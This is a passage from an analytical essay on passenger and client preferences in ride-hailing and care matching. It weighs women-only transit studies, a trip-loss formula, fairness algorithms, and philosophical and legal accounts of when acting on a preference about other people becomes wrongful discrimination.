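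At first the women chose which car to ride in. The app paid the same for either, then offered up to 20 cents more for the mixed car. About a quarter of the women still chose the women's car on some rides, giving up the equivalent of 20 percent of the fare. They did this even though the women's car was at least as crowded as the others.

Later the app randomly assigned each woman to a car and paid the same for both. After each ride she reported whether a stranger had touched her intentionally, made comments or stared in a way that made her uncomfortable. Physical harassment fell by half, from 2.6 percent of rides in the mixed cars to 1.3 percent in the women's car. Harassment of any kind fell much less, from 17 percent to about 14 percent, and the study found no clear effect on comments or staring. The abstract of the published version, *Demand for Safe Space* (Kondylis, Legovini and colleagues,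 2025), reports a 50 percent reduction in "harassment", but in the detailed draft that figure applies only to physical harassment.

Many men ignored the rule, and 29 percent of the passengers in the women's car were men, compared with 58 percent in the mixed cars. Physical harassment fell by 68 percent where relatively few men broke the rule, but where many did, the reduction was about a third as large and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The absence of men, rather than some other feature of the car, therefore probably protected the women.

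The experiment compares two cars in a system that already has a women's car. It can't show whether the policy reduced harassment overall, because men who wanted to harass women could have moved to the mixed cars. Kondylis and colleagues found no signs of this. For instance, the share of men in one car had no effect on harassment in the other. This is some evidence against displacement, but they treat it as only a partial test.

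They were more worried about women who stayed in the mixed cars. Men in a focus group described the attitude that a woman who enters a mixed car "has to accept that I touch her". In a test of how quickly people associate pictures with words, both men and women linked women in the mixed cars with openness to sexual advances. Women who believed most people thought this way were 79 percent more likely to say they used the women's car, according to the published abstract.

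*Demand for 'Safe Spaces'*, a World Bank brief on the study by Andrade, Kondylis and colleagues, attributes only 40 percent of the value of the women's car to avoiding harassment. The researchers suspect that part of the rest comes from fear of breaking a norm. They estimate that the policy may harm women as much as its protection benefits them. This conclusion is less secure than the result on touching because the women's cars had existed for about ten years when the study began, so the researchers could not compare attitudes before and after they were introduced.

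### Mexico City's changing hours

Mexico City's subway reserves three of nine cars for women and children up to 12, according to Michigan Public (2024). The reservation applies until 10 a.m. and again from 2 p.m. *Benefits and Unintended Consequences of Gender Segregation in Public Transportation* (Aguilar Esteva, Gutierrez and Soto Villagrán, 2021) uses these hours as a natural experiment, comparing passengers who boarded shortly before the rule started or stopped with passengers who boarded shortly after. People who board at 9:50 and at 10:10 should be much alike, so a sudden difference in what they experience is probably due to the rule. The survey covered 5,000 people, according to a 2018 conference summary by Aguilar and colleagues.

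Sexual harassment of women was 2.9 percentage points lower when the rule applied. Because the study compares times of day instead of cars, this figure can include harassment that moves from one car to another, which the Rio experiment had to leave out. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Viajemos Seguras en el Transporte Público de la Ciudad de México*, a summary of an earlier evaluation by the same researchers, reports a reduction of more than 11 points after controlling for other variables. Because the estimate changes so much with the choice of controls, it is better evidence that harassment fell than of how much it fell. The bank rates the evidence on the program as mixed.

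The rule also harmed men. Nonsexual aggression among them, such as insults and shoving, rose by 15.3 points, perhaps because the rule squeezes them into fewer cars. The 2018 summary said it was unclear whether the program did more good than harm. The 2021 article says that the results "do not imply" that its harms outweigh its benefits. Being shoved is usually less serious than being groped, so the larger change in aggression does not show that the program did more harm than good.

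### From a train to a car

On a crowded train, a man can grope a woman without her knowing who did it. A ride-hailing passenger is usually alone with one person, whose name the company knows. Matching removes the only man from the car, while the women's car in Rio still had many, which suggests that matching could reduce the risk on a single trip by more than half. But the Rio study measured mostly lesser incidents, which happened on one mixed-car ride in six, and it can't show how matching affects serious assaults, which passengers report on one trip in 500,000.

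A ride app may also shift danger from one woman to another more easily than a train does. When a passenger asks for a woman driver, a dangerous man who would have driven her is free to take the next request, which may come from a woman who did not ask.

The finding on stigma may also apply here. Once an app offers women drivers, people may ask why a woman who was assaulted did not choose one, even though she may have requested one and found none available. Uber and Lyft could survey attitudes in cities before and after they introduce the option. The researchers in Rio started too late to do this.

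The train studies provide little evidence about drivers. Nobody on a train earns more or less because of the women's car, and the studies measured passengers' experiences in a shared space. A woman who drives at night faces a series of strangers, any of whom may be drunk, and she can't move away from them as a train passenger could by changing cars. Uber's experiment is better evidence about her situation, despite the missing numbers.

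Pooled rides, in which strangers going the same way share a car, are more like trains. *El papel de las aplicaciones de movilidad y su impacto*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, found that women in Mexico City were 64.4 percent less likely than men to share app rides with strangers and 2.14 times as likely to share their trip details by phone. These figures are consistent with women avoiding pooling because they feel unsafe, but they don't show how many would pool if the other passengers were women.

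If half of the passengers heading in a woman's direction are women, choosing an all-women pool would halve the number of people she could share with, and she would often wait longer or take a bigger detour. The men she excludes would lose some chances of a cheaper ride. No passenger would lose pay, so allowing this preference is easier to justify than allowing one that excludes drivers.

### Who loses trips?

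Suppose 100 drivers are idle, 20 of them women, and each can take one trip. Sixty passengers request rides, and the app assigns them at random. On average, the women drivers get 12 trips in total and the men get 48.

If 20 of the 60 passengers ask for a woman and the app honors every request, the 20 women drivers get 20 trips and the men get the other 40. Each man's chance of a trip falls from 60 to 50 percent.

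A comparable case involves a preference that almost everyone would condemn. There are again 100 drivers, and 20 of them belong to a racial minority. Twenty passengers refuse to ride with minority drivers, so the app assigns them to 20 of the 80 other drivers. The remaining 40 requests go at random to the 80 drivers still free, including all 20 minority drivers. The minority drivers get 10 trips instead of 12, so they lose one sixth of their work, as the men did in the other case.

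The match is not a coincidence. Let *N* be the number of drivers, *R* the number of requests, and *k* the number of requests that exclude a group, with *R* no greater than *N*. Without the preference, every driver's chance of a trip is *R*/*N*. With it, the *k* requests use up *k* drivers from the favored group. The other *R* − *k* requests go at random to the remaining *N* − *k* drivers, so each excluded driver's chance is (*R* − *k*)/(*N* − *k*). Dividing the new chance by the old one gives the share of their trips that excluded drivers keep:

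(1 − *k*/*R*) / (1 − *k*/*N*)

In both examples this is (2/3)/(4/5), or 5/6. The size of the excluded group does not appear in the formula because each member competes for the same leftover requests against the same number of drivers, whether the group has 20 members or 80. The calculation for the care aides works the same way, with ten workers and nine visits.

The formula holds only while *k* is no larger than the number of favored drivers. With only 20 women drivers, the app runs out of them at 20 requests. If the other passengers who wanted a woman accept a man, men's trips never fall below 40. In the other case, the 80 drivers outside the minority can serve all 60 passengers, so *k* never exceeds the limit.

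| Passengers with the preference | Men's trips when passengers prefer women | Minority drivers' trips when passengers exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 12 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 |

A majority can therefore shut a minority out completely while every passenger still gets a ride. Passengers who want women drivers can shut men out completely only if they would rather have no ride than a male driver. If all 60 insisted on a woman, men would get no trips, but 40 passengers would get no ride, so the company has a commercial reason not to offer a strict filter for women drivers. It has no such reason to prevent racial exclusion, since every passenger would still get a ride.

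If there are as many requests as drivers (*R* = *N*), the share is 1 and nobody loses a trip. The preference then only changes who travels with whom, and the burden is waiting, as in Uber's example with two riders. Drivers may well be scarce late on weekend nights, when attacks are most common, so men could lose few trips to an option limited to those hours, though longer drives to each pickup would still take some of their time.

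When fewer passengers make these requests, counting lost trips is not enough to distinguish the acceptable preference from the unacceptable one. If 20 passengers have the preference, men lose eight trips under the women's option, while minority drivers lose only two under the racial exclusion. A company that judged preferences by total trips lost would wrongly object to the women's option first. The loss per excluded driver is the same in both cases, a tenth of a trip on average. To treat the two preferences differently at this level, the company needs a reason based on why passengers hold them or how exclusion affects people beyond the lost trip. It could also compensate the drivers who lose trips, but that would not make a racial exclusion acceptable.

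### When passengers cancel instead

Passengers can also exclude drivers by canceling after the match. In *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020), Xu and Xu modeled riders who see the driver's name and photo once matched and cancel if they dislike what they see. At the time, riders could cancel for free within the first two minutes. A company that wants to avoid cancellations will send riders the drivers they favor, especially when riders are scarce, and the other drivers will get less work.

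Xu and Xu's system makes two plans from past data. One maximizes the company's expected profit, and the other maximizes trips for whichever group of drivers gets the fewest relative to its capacity. When a request arrives, the software follows the profit plan with probability α and the fairness plan with probability β, which add up to at most 1. Xu and Xu proved that their better algorithm achieves at least about 0.46α of the highest possible profit and 0.46β of the highest possible fairness. With α and β both at one half, it guarantees about 23 percent of each. These guarantees are low partly because they cover the worst case, but no algorithm could guarantee more than 51 percent of either against the same benchmarks.

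Despite the paper's title, this measure of fairness counts trips, not income. A group could receive its full share of trips and still earn less because its trips were shorter. The system also has to sort drivers by traits such as race or sex to identify which group is getting less than its share.

*Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms* (Nanda, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier model of rush hours, when drivers are scarce and can be choosy. In the model, drivers can reject passengers but are removed if they reject too many. The paper's algorithm guarantees at least α/*e* of the best profit and β/*e* of the best fairness to passengers, where 1/*e* is about 0.37. Sending drivers the passengers they tend to reject helps those passengers, but it causes more cancellations and leaves fewer drivers on the road. The paper cites a report that Black users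 of ride-hailing apps waited 1 minute and 43 seconds longer than white users on average.

If passengers can cancel, refusing their filter can leave minority drivers with fewer trips than applying it would. Suppose the app with 100 drivers ignores the 20 passengers who want to exclude minority drivers, but lets them cancel. On average, four of them get a minority driver, cancel and take someone else. The minority drivers keep only the eight trips from the other 40 passengers. With the filter they would have had ten, because the app would have sent them more of those passengers. These losses are a reason to watch for discriminatory cancellations and to give drivers who lose a trip this way priority for the next one, as Xu and Xu's fairness plan might do. Since the app can give the minority drivers at least 12 trips from the other 40 passengers, the cancellations are a poor argument for applying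 the filter.

The effect on real drivers also depends on what they earned before. Xu and Xu quote a 2017 report in which Black drivers for Uber and Lyft earned $13.96 an hour, compared with $16.08 for all others, and women earned $14.26, compared with $16.61 for men. Cancellations probably explain only part of these gaps, and the figures are too old to show how Women Preferences or Women+ Connect has affected pay. If the gaps persist, an option that favors women drivers shifts work toward a lower-paid group, whereas excluding Black drivers takes work away from a group that already earns less. Uber and Lyft could measure the change by comparing men's and women's hourly earnings, and passengers' waiting times, in each city before and after the launch.

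## What makes a preference wrong to act on?

Counting lost trips doesn't distinguish a request for a woman driver from a refusal of Black drivers, since each excluded driver may lose the same amount of work in both cases. To explain the difference, some philosophers ask whether the preference deserves any weight, and others ask what acting on it does to the person it excludes. A good account should explain why a woman may ask for a woman to drive her home at night but a white client may not refuse Black home aides, or show that one of these judgments is wrong.

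### Preferences that should not count

The problem is most acute for utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. Many modern utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want, so they start out giving weight to every preference, including a racist's. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a majority despises a minority so much that merely knowing it exists upsets them. If the minority is small enough, removing it raises total welfare. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no real Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was intense enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the desires need not be intense if enough people share them.

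The same arithmetic undermines giving racist preferences less weight. Suppose that taking a Black aide off a district's schedule lowers her welfare by 100 units and raises that of each client who wants it by one unit. Her loss is outweighed once there are 101 such clients. If the agency cuts the weight of their wishes by 99 percent, it is outweighed once there are 10,001. Chang therefore argues for leaving such preferences out completely. This is also an argument against treating them as soft preferences in an allocation agent, because the agent may serve hundreds of thousands of users.

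The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. This rules out the preference of a client who wants Black aides to lose work. But a client who wishes the aides well and only wants someone else to bathe him shows no malice, so Harsanyi's rule allows his preference, as it does the woman rider's.

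The computer scientist Stuart Russell adopted Harsanyi's argument for AI systems in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes Alice's happiness as her own well-being plus Bob's well-being multiplied by a factor *C*, which measures how much she cares about him. If she enjoys his misery, *C* is negative, and Russell thinks designers may reasonably make a system disregard it. But people also compare themselves with each other. If *E* measures Alice's envy when Bob is better off, and *P* her pride when she is, her happiness becomes

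(1 + *E* + *P*) × Alice's well-being + (*C* − *E* − *P*) × Bob's well-being.

Envy and pride therefore affect the weight on Bob's well-being just as malice does, and they are so common that a system that ignored them would ignore much of what people want. A client who is indifferent to his aide has a *C* of zero, so the formula gives no reason to reject his request.

Harsanyi had another filter that excludes more preferences. He counted only informed preferences, which are those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, a pneumonia patient who asks for a drug that doesn't work against his type of the disease. His informed preference is for the drug that does. The paper also describes how people learn attitudes from experience and then apply them too broadly, as when someone resents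 a stranger whose accent reminds him of a bad teacher. A client who refuses Black aides because he believes that they steal, or because one of them once treated him roughly, might well drop the request if he knew the facts about the aide assigned to him.

The same is true of the woman rider, though. If she knew everything about the drivers nearby, she would ask for a safe one, and nearly all the men would qualify. Full information could remove both preferences, so that can't be why only one of them is acceptable.

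### Preferences about what other people get

In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets herself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose healthy citizens want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than to a Black patient who needs it more. If officials count this preference, the Black patient's chances depend on what others think of him as well as on who needs the medicine. For Dworkin, this violates the patient's right to be treated as an equal, even if the officials weigh everyone's preferences on the same scale. Kind preferences distort the result too. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and from theirs.

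Dworkin called this double counting. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving out someone's external preferences undercounts him. The lawyer Michael Winger objected in a letter to the editors that arguments for charity and welfare programs must also depend on external preferences. Dworkin's essay contains part of an answer, because he allows arguments that don't rely on preferences, such as the argument that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. Chang agrees with Hart that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin has to prove, but keeps the distinction because utilitarianism starts from equal concern for everyone, and a preference that some people get less because of who they are contradicts that.

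The rider's and the client's preferences seem personal rather than external, since each person asks about their own ride or bath. Dworkin discussed a similar case, a white student who wants white classmates. He called this personal preference "parasitic" on external preferences, because such a student often has contempt for Black people or racist political convictions. Where prejudice is widespread, nobody can separate the personal preferences from the external ones. Dworkin concluded that satisfying people's preferences can't justify a disadvantage to a group that suffers from prejudice, unless the same disadvantage would be justified without the prejudice.

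This test separates the two cases fairly well. A client would have little reason to care about his aide's race if nobody thought less of Black people, but women would still have reason to worry about being alone in a car with a man even if nobody thought less of men, because men commit most sexual assaults. The test gives a more awkward result for minorities. Dworkin treated some Black people's preference for lawyers of their own race as external, so a Black client who asks for a Black aide would need a justification that doesn't rest on his preference, such as an argument about equality.

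Chang gives more weight than Dworkin does to preferences about one's own life that come from moral or political views. For example, Chang objects that Dworkin's theory would ignore the satisfaction some people get from recycling out of conviction. On Chang's account, such views stop counting only when people try to impose them on others. This protects the Orthodox man's preference for a roommate with the same dietary rules, but it also seems to let back in the white client's preference, which concerns only his own bath. Dworkin's theory handles the client's case better, though it requires someone to judge why people want what they want.

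In *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986, Goodin (2010) asks at which point an institution should stop a bad preference. An output filter blocks certain results, as a constitutional right does, whereas an input filter keeps the preference from being counted at all. Goodin favors input filters because an institution that officially takes account of contempt for someone already disrespects her, even if the contempt never changes its decisions. Suppose an agency's software adds a one-minute penalty to matches with Black aides, but the penalty never changes a match. An input filter would still forbid the penalty, even though an output filter would have no result to block.

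Goodin also looks for reasons to ignore such preferences that the people who hold them could accept. Many people have preferences about their own preferences. A man who is uneasy with Black aides may wish he weren't, and an agency that ignores his unease respects what he wants on reflection. People may also agree to stop meddling in each other's lives so that others will leave them alone. This bargain offers little to a majority that will never need the minority's restraint, and Goodin concedes that such a majority will accept it only out of moral conviction.

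### When everyone agrees

Economists use the term Pareto principle for the idea that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proved that this principle can conflict with even a minimal amount of personal freedom. A company may therefore have to judge preferences even if it acts only on those to which everyone involved agrees.

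In Sen's example, two people have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A retelling on the economics website Econlib calls them Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he relishes the thought of Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself. If society respects Lewd's choice about his own reading, it must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". If it respects Prude's, it must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". The ranking is circular, so no outcome is best.

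Sen concluded that unanimity is sometimes a bad reason to act, because it can rest on people's wishes about each other's lives. The philosopher Allan Gibbard answered that people can waive their rights. If both men prefer it, they can agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Chang defends this solution, arguing that liberals should respect the freedom to make such agreements.

Suppose a Black aide would rather not visit a client who insults her, and the client doesn't want her to come either. On Gibbard's view, she may give up her claim to the visit, but the agency has to ask her. It can't assume she consents because the visit would be unpleasant. Even her consent may not settle the matter. If she needs the hours, she may agree only because refusing would make things worse, and her colleagues will suffer if other clients learn that insults get them a different aide. The woman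 rider usually can't argue that everyone involved agrees, because the man who would have driven her wants the fare.

### A theorem about individual sovereignty

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives up the Pareto principle and keeps personal freedom. In the paper's model, each person has an outcome of her own, such as what she consumes, and society chooses among lotteries over everyone's outcomes. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

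- Each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each result by its probability and adding up.
- Each person may care about what others get, but not about how their outcomes are correlated with her own.
- If two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society ranks them as she does. Mori calls this individual sovereignty.

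Under the assumption about correlation, a person's utility splits into a part about her own outcome and a part about everyone else's. When only her own outcome changes, the part about others stays the same, so a society that follows her ranking can only be following the part about herself. Mori proves that society's utility must then take the form

*b*₁*u*₁(*x*₁) + *b*₂*u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *b*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

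where *x*₁ is the outcome of person 1, *u*₁ is the part of her utility that concerns herself, and *b*₁ is a positive weight. What people want for others drops out, except that it may influence the weights. Dworkin reached a similar conclusion by judging external preferences unfit to count, whereas Mori derives it from respect for each person's choices about her own life.

Prejudice can return through the weights, which Mori proposes to set by taking the geometric mean of how all members of society compare one person's gain with another's. Suppose three people compare an improvement for a Black aide with one for a white client. Two think hers matters half as much as his, and the third thinks they matter equally. The geometric mean is the cube root of ½ × ½ × 1, so her improvement gets about 63 percent of the weight of his. Mori acknowledges this danger and considers it a reason to have courts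 and constitutions that can protect people from prejudice.

The theorem is much less useful for matching people with each other. Sovereignty applies only when a choice affects one person, and sending a client a different aide also changes the aides' working day. When each person's outcome is the partner they get, any two different sets of matches differ for at least two people, and Mori shows that sovereignty then places no restriction on what society may prefer. A user who asks for a certain kind of driver or aide therefore can't claim that the choice concerns only her.

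Mori finds one exception, for two-sided markets, such as riders and drivers, where anyone can remain unmatched and people care only about what happens to others on their own side. A woman who only wants to get home safely fits this description, and so does a client who wants a white aide for himself but has no wishes about what else Black aides get. The theorem removes only what people want for others, so both requests would count in full.

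Researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on the right goals, have encountered a more general version of this problem. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A scheduler that filters out Black aides could do exactly what its operator wants and still fail at social alignment.

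*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI systems should aim to add up preferences. It argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in the system should agree on those standards. On this view, an assistant that helps someone find a partner may honor a preference that a dispatcher assigning work should refuse. The law likewise treats roommates and employees differently. But the people who set the dispatcher's standards would still need to know what makes excluding someone wrong.

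### What exclusion does to a person

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans someone. To demean someone is to treat her as a person of lower worth from a position of power or status. Whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in a particular society, regardless of what anyone intended or felt. The note about race on Brenda Chaney's assignment sheet demeaned her because white Americans have a long history of treating Black people as inferior. A request for a woman driver may offend a man, but it doesn't usually mark men as inferior in a society where they have held most of the power.

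Hellman's account explains why the two requests differ even when workers lose equally from both. It is harder to apply to exclusions that nobody sees, such as a small weight in a scheduler's formula. She can reply that an act may demean someone who never learns of it, just as an insult in a language the listener doesn't understand is still an insult. But people also disagree about what acts mean. The men who sued Uber believe that its feature labels them as dangerous, and her account gives no simple way to prove them wrong.

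In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when the decision-maker's reasoning disrespects someone as a person, either by giving her interests too little weight or by ignoring that she makes her own choices. A client who treats an aide's lost wages as unimportant because the aide is Black disrespects her in the first way. Judging people by statistics is not always disrespectful, he thinks, but the decision-maker must give proper weight to the available evidence of how an individual has chosen to act.

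A company must do more than its customers to meet this standard. A woman ordering a ride knows almost nothing about the male drivers nearby, whereas Uber knows the long, spotless record of a driver like Hans Ruud, one of the men who sued it. If the company passes him over as though it knew only his sex, he has some reason to complain. Software has no attitudes, so Eidelson's account has to apply to the people who design it and decide how to use it.

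Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm to people who are badly off matters more. This covers hidden exclusions, because an aide who loses shifts is worse off whether or not she knows why. Losing a trip also matters more if the driver is poor. However, this account makes the wrong depend on the balance of gains and losses. Suppose a white patient refuses a well-paid Black surgeon who has plenty of other patients. The refusal may hardly harm the surgeon, so the hospital would have only a weak reason not to schedule around it. Lippert-Rasmussen could point to wider effects, such as encouraging other patients to do the same, but the objection would then depend on how many of them heard about the case.

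Sophia Moreau argued in a 2010 article that people should be free to decide where to work or live without having to treat traits such as their race as a drawback. An aide lacks this freedom if she must think about which towns accept Black aides before she chooses an agency. In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Moreau adds that discrimination can wrong people by giving them a lower standing than others, or by denying them goods they need to take part in society as equals.

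Both the rider and the driver can appeal to Moreau's idea of freedom. A man who drives at night may have to treat his sex as a drawback, but so may a woman who stays home because she is afraid to travel alone. Her claim looks stronger because she loses the ability to go out, while he usually loses only some of his trips. The white client's claim is much weaker, since an agency that sends him a Black aide doesn't make him treat his own race as a drawback. Moreau's account suits cases in which exclusion wrongs people in several ways at once. When the considerations Moreau identifies conflict, as they might for a man who depends on night driving to pay his rent, people still have to weigh them without a formula.

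### When customers' reactions are part of the job

An employer may object that the workers it turned away would not have done the job equally well. If a client relaxes with one aide and panics with another, the aide who calms him seems better at caring for him. In a 1983 article, Alan Wertheimer called traits that produce such reactions "reaction qualifications" and contrasted them with technical qualifications, such as the ability to take a pulse. People who believe that jobs should go to those who perform best can't simply dismiss customers' reactions, because teachers, salespeople and therapists do much of their work through the reactions they produce. Nobody objects when a theater hires the comedian who makes its audience laugh.

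In his essay, Dworkin shows where this reasoning can lead by imagining unprejudiced admissions officers in Texas just after the Second World War. They notice that corporate law firms that hired Black lawyers would lose business, and conclude that the state should train only white lawyers. Dworkin also recalls that President Lowell of Harvard defended a quota on Jewish students decades earlier by arguing that other men were more likely to become leaders. These predictions about how other people would react may well have been accurate. Dworkin replies that a neutral aim, such as prosperity, doesn't make an argument fair if it relies on prejudice to reach that aim.

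One proposal is therefore to count customers' reactions unless they rest on prejudice. This permits the comedian, and it permits a rape crisis center to hire women as counselors. A woman who has been raped may be unable to talk to a man about it even if she has no contempt for men, and helping her talk is the purpose of the service. The customer-preference rule has a similar exception for businesses that could not otherwise perform their primary service.

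But the absence of contempt doesn't always settle whether to act on a preference. A woman who was attacked by a Black man may afterwards be unable to talk freely to any Black man, and her reaction also comes from an injury. A clinic could reasonably look for a counselor she can talk to. A menu that let every patient exclude Black counselors would be much harder to defend, because most patients who used it would not have her reason.

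Andrew Mason's 2017 article, *Appearance, Discrimination, and Reaction Qualifications*, extended the debate to people's looks. Customers may buy more from attractive staff without believing that less attractive people are worth less, so a rule against prejudice would let shops hire by appearance. But if most employers hire this way, the same people lose one job after another, and common standards of beauty tend to count against older people and racial minorities. A reaction can be innocent in each customer and still be a bad basis for distributing work. This is a particular concern for an allocation agent, which adds up the reactions of all its users.

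### Fear of men and fear of a racial group

A passenger who refuses Black drivers might say that he has nothing against them, but has read that police arrest Black Americans for violent crimes at a higher rate than white Americans. He claims to reason as the woman does, judging a stranger by his group because he can't find out more before the car arrives. Nearly everyone either passenger avoids is harmless. Even if male drivers had committed every serious assault in Uber's published count, there would have been about one for every 400,000 trips with a male driver, assuming men drove four fifths of the trips.

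Vulnerability gives people a strong claim to protection, but it doesn't show that excluding a group is an acceptable way to provide it. Defenders of the woman's request often mention that she is physically vulnerable, because she is alone with a stranger who could overpower her. But a passenger who fears robbery is alone in the same car, and the white care client is more exposed than either of them, since he is undressed and may be too frail to resist.

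The evidence that one group poses a greater risk than another is much stronger for sex than for race. Men commit the great majority of sexual assaults across very different societies. Differences in arrests between racial groups vary from place to place and partly reflect poverty and policing, which is a good reason to reject many racial fears as exaggerated. But if the strength of the evidence decided which preferences were acceptable, a company could exclude a racial group wherever the correlation was strong enough, and a learning system with millions of records could keep finding such correlations for some group in some district. Most people who reject a racial filter would still reject it if the data supported it more strongly.

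A history of subordination helps explain why excluding Black drivers is worse than excluding male drivers. Excluding Black drivers adds to disadvantages that earlier exclusions created, including the poverty that contributes to crime statistics. Men as a group have no comparable history. But many male drivers are immigrants or belong to racial minorities, and a Black man loses the same fare as a white man when a passenger asks for a woman. He may also recognize in the request an old suspicion that Black men are sexually dangerous, which has led to killings. Even where a group has no such history, there can be other objections to excluding it. A woman who refused male drivers because she found their conversation dull would exclude the same men as a woman concerned for her safety, but for a much worse reason.

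A company should also honor any such request only if nothing less exclusionary, such as cameras, would protect the passenger equally well. But this condition doesn't distinguish the two fears, because the passenger who fears Black drivers could say that no camera reassures him.

The remaining difference is whether the excluded people keep adequate options, as men usually do and a minority may not. But whether they do depends on how many people make the request. If one passenger in a thousand refuses Black drivers, those drivers lose almost nothing, yet few people would think that makes it right for the company to grant the request.

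Each of these differences fails in some cases, but not all in the same ones. The woman's request has good evidence behind it and leaves men with other work, and men are not a historically subordinated group. The racial refusal has weaker evidence and repeats an old exclusion, even when it costs drivers little income. A defender of the woman's request therefore has to rely on several differences together, and some of them could change. Her request would be harder to defend if cameras turned out to prevent as many assaults, or if so many passengers used the option that men could no longer earn a living by driving. The comparison does show that her fear being reasonable is not enough to justify a company in excluding men.

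### When refusal may cost a life

Refusing racist preferences is harder to defend in organ donation, because someone other than the person who holds the preference may die as a result. In 1998 the family of a man who had died in Sheffield, England, offered his organs on condition that they went to white patients, and the health service accepted. The government later appointed a panel to investigate. In its February 2000 report, the panel rejected all conditions, racist or not, because it held that people should donate altruistically and that organs should go to the patients in greatest need.

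The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson criticized this reasoning in *What's Not Wrong with Conditional Organ Donation?* (2003). He pointed out that making a racist offer is different from accepting one. A doctor can condemn the family and still think the hospital should take the organs. The appeal to need doesn't settle the question either, since an organ the hospital turns down meets nobody's need.

Suppose a Black patient is at the top of the list for a kidney, followed by a white patient. If the donor's family attaches no condition, the Black patient gets the kidney. If the hospital accepts a whites-only condition, the white patient gets it, and everyone below him on the list moves up, including other Black patients. If the hospital refuses, nobody gets it. Accepting the condition makes no patient wait longer than refusing would, but it deprives the Black patient of a kidney that an unconditional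 gift would have provided. Anyone who defends a harm-based account, such as Lippert-Rasmussen's, has to specify which comparison matters.

The best practical argument for refusing conditions is that accepting them could lead later donors to impose their own. Suppose that accepting conditions gains two donors in every thousand but leads 50 others, who would have donated unconditionally, to exclude Black patients. The service could give Black patients priority for organs from the remaining 948, though blood and tissue types would limit how well this worked. Nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this, so the argument depends on a guess. Hellman and Goodin offer a reason that doesn't depend on the numbers, which is that a public service insults patients when it sorts them by race at a family's request, even if doing so saves a life. It is much less clear whether avoiding that insult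 justifies a patient's death.

The conditions people place on organ donation also differ. Since 2010, British policy has let the transplant service consider a request that a dead donor's organ go to a relative or close friend, but only if the family's consent doesn't depend on it and no other patient has an urgent claim. A mother who wants to save her daughter cares about a particular person, and her request doesn't rank anyone by race.

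The argument for accepting the Sheffield organs is weaker in home care, because organs soon become useless, whereas an aide whom a client refuses can work for someone else and the client can change his mind. The closest parallel is a frail man who would really go without washing or medicine rather than let a Black aide help him. The moral case for sending someone he will accept is stronger in that situation, although Title VII still makes no exception for race. The agency would also have to find out whether he means it, because clients who know such threats work have a reason to make them.

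## May honoring a preference change the price?

Honoring a preference about other people can change a price in three ways. The company might add a surcharge for the user who asks, such as an extra $5 an hour when a care agency's client requests a woman. It might give a discount based on the other party's trait, such as a delivery app waiving its fee on orders from restaurants with Black owners. Or the price might rise without the company setting a surcharge. If many passengers want women drivers and few women drive, software that raises fares when drivers are scarce will make a woman driver cost more than a man.

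### Ladies' Day in California

In the spring of 1979, an 18-year-old named Koire visited several car washes in Orange County, California, on "Ladies' Day" and asked to pay the women's price, but they refused. Jezebel's, a nightclub that let women in free and charged men $2 on its regular "Ladies' Night," also refused him the women's price. Koire sued under California's Unruh Act. He lost at trial but won in the California Supreme Court in *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985).

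Jezebel's resembles a matching app because its customers came partly to meet each other. Free entry brought in women, which made the club more attractive to men, so the discount served the men's preference about who else would be there. The club called the mixing of men and women a socially desirable goal. The court replied that this goal was "a far cry" from the policies that had justified exceptions to the Act, such as providing housing for the elderly.

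The court also rejected profit as a defense. It said that a lower rate for all of a hotel's gay guests, or all its straight guests, would be just as unlawful, even though it might make the hotel more money. Jezebel's claimed it would have to close without the discount, but the court did not consider that decisive and pointed out that the club could lower its price for everyone one night a week.

The businesses also argued that such a small price difference harmed nobody. But the Act set minimum damages, $250 at the time, regardless of what the customer had lost, and the court concluded that the legislature regarded sex discrimination by a business as harmful in itself. The court added that such discounts reinforce stereotypes about both sexes. It criticized Washington's highest court for upholding a basketball team's "Ladies' Night" partly on the ground that women were less interested in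 basketball.

Companies can still offer discounts on conditions that any customer can meet, such as presenting a coupon or booking ahead. Discounts for children and the elderly can also be lawful, because many of them earn little and other statutes support treating them differently. A price that depends on sex requires a "compelling social policy," so a ride company that charged men and women differently for safety reasons would have to show that such a policy justified the difference.

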